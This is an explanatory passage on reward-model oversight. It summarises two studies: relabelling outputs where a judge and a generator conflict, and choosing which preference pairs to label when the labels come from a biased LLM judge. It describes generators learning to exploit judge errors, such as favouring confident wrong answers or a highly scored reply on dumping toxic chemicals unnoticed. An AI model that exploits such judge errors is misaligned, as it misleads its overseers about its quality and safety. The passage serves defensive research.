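Labels collected before training cannot cover everything a generator may later learn to write, and a limit on KL divergence restricts improvement as well as damage. Developers can instead label new outputs as the generator changes and retrain the judge on them. If the outputs are sampled at random, their labels can also serve as the audit that each new version needs. Auditing only outputs that look suspicious would make the judge seem less accurate than it is. However the outputs are chosen, labellers need enough time and expertise to avoid being misled as the outputs become more persuasive.

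Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for outputs on which the judge and the generator conflict. For each prompt, the generator writes several replies, and the method compares the judge's score $r(y)$ for each reply with the logarithm of the generator's probability of writing it:

$$\text{conflict}(y) = \left|\frac{r(y)-\bar r}{s_r}-\frac{\ln\pi(y)-\overline{\ln\pi}}{s_\pi}\right|$$

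The bars denote averages over the replies to that prompt, and $s_r$ and $s_\pi$ are the standard deviations. If the judge scores a reply 1.5 standard deviations above average and the generator's log-probability for it is 1 standard deviation below average, the conflict is 2.5. The method selects prompts where the judge and the generator rank the replies differently and the average conflict is high. It then collects labels for those replies, retrains the judge on the labels and trains the generator with the new judge.

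When the judge and the generator disagree, the judge may know something the generator does not, or one of them may be wrong. In one example, neither model had been trained on environmental crime. The generator gave a low probability to a reply explaining how to dump toxic chemicals unnoticed, but the judge scored it highly. Without a new label, training would have made the generator more likely to give that reply.

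The team tested the method with a 6.9-billion-parameter generator and a 1-billion-parameter judge, both trained on incomplete data. The table shows the generator's average score, measured by a stronger reward model, when GPT-4o supplied the new labels. Lower scores are better for safety and higher ones for helpfulness. A stricter conflict threshold selects fewer replies, and each random sample was the same size as the selected set.

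| Replies given new labels | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Random, larger set | 2.04 | 0.24 |
| High conflict, larger set | 1.31 | 2.35 |
| Random, smaller set | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| High conflict, smaller set | −3.53 | 3.31 |

Choosing replies by conflict beat random choice in every comparison. Results were better with fewer labels, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that the most extreme conflicts are the most useful. But fewer labels also gave better results when replies were chosen at random, which their explanation cannot account for. No people labelled replies in these experiments, so the results do not show how well the method works with human labelling mistakes.

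The method detects conflicts between the judge and the generator, so it cannot find an error they share, such as favouring confident wrong answers. Shared errors become more likely as training continues, because the generator learns to give high probability to whatever the judge scores highly. The first round of relabelling may therefore reveal more errors than later rounds.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, address a different choice, which is what to have labelled when most of the labels will come from a biased model. Their method, NAOD, combines a few human labels with many from the model and estimates people's preferences and the model's bias together. This is hard if the better reply in most pairs is also the longer one, because the model's choice could then reflect either quality or length. When one number describes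 the preference and another describes the bias, the information that the labels give about the preference is

$$A-\frac{C^2}{D}$$

Here $A$ is the information the pairs would give about the preference if the bias were known, $D$ is the information they give about the bias, and $C$ measures how far the two overlap. If $A$ and $D$ are both 10, a set of pairs with no overlap gives 10 units of information about the preference, while a set with $C$ at 9 gives only 1.9. NAOD chooses pairs with little overlap and gives priority to those that bear on preferences likely to change what a trained generator writes.

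The team tested NAOD on votes from Chatbot Arena, using 17 models as the biased labellers, with 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 model labels. They measured how far a generator optimised for the estimated preferences would fall short of one optimised for people's preferences. With NAOD, this shortfall was 29.1% smaller than with an otherwise identical method that ignored the overlap, and 59% smaller than with randomly chosen pairs. The common approach of choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes did much worse than random choice.

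NAOD hardly changed how often the estimated preferences predicted people's votes. Accuracy was 58.27% with NAOD, 58.21% with the method that ignored the overlap, and 58.22% with random choice. The team also did not train a generator, so they calculated the shortfall from a preference model fitted to other human votes.

NAOD can do worse than the simpler method when there is too little data on the model's bias. It learns what kinds of bias to look for from earlier comparisons that both people and the model have labelled. In a simulation, the simpler method was better when these earlier comparisons were scarce. The two methods were about equal when there were as many earlier comparisons as new model labels, and NAOD was better when there were twice as many. The Chatbot Arena test had 8,575 earlier comparisons for at most 1,024 new model labels, which is well above that ratio.
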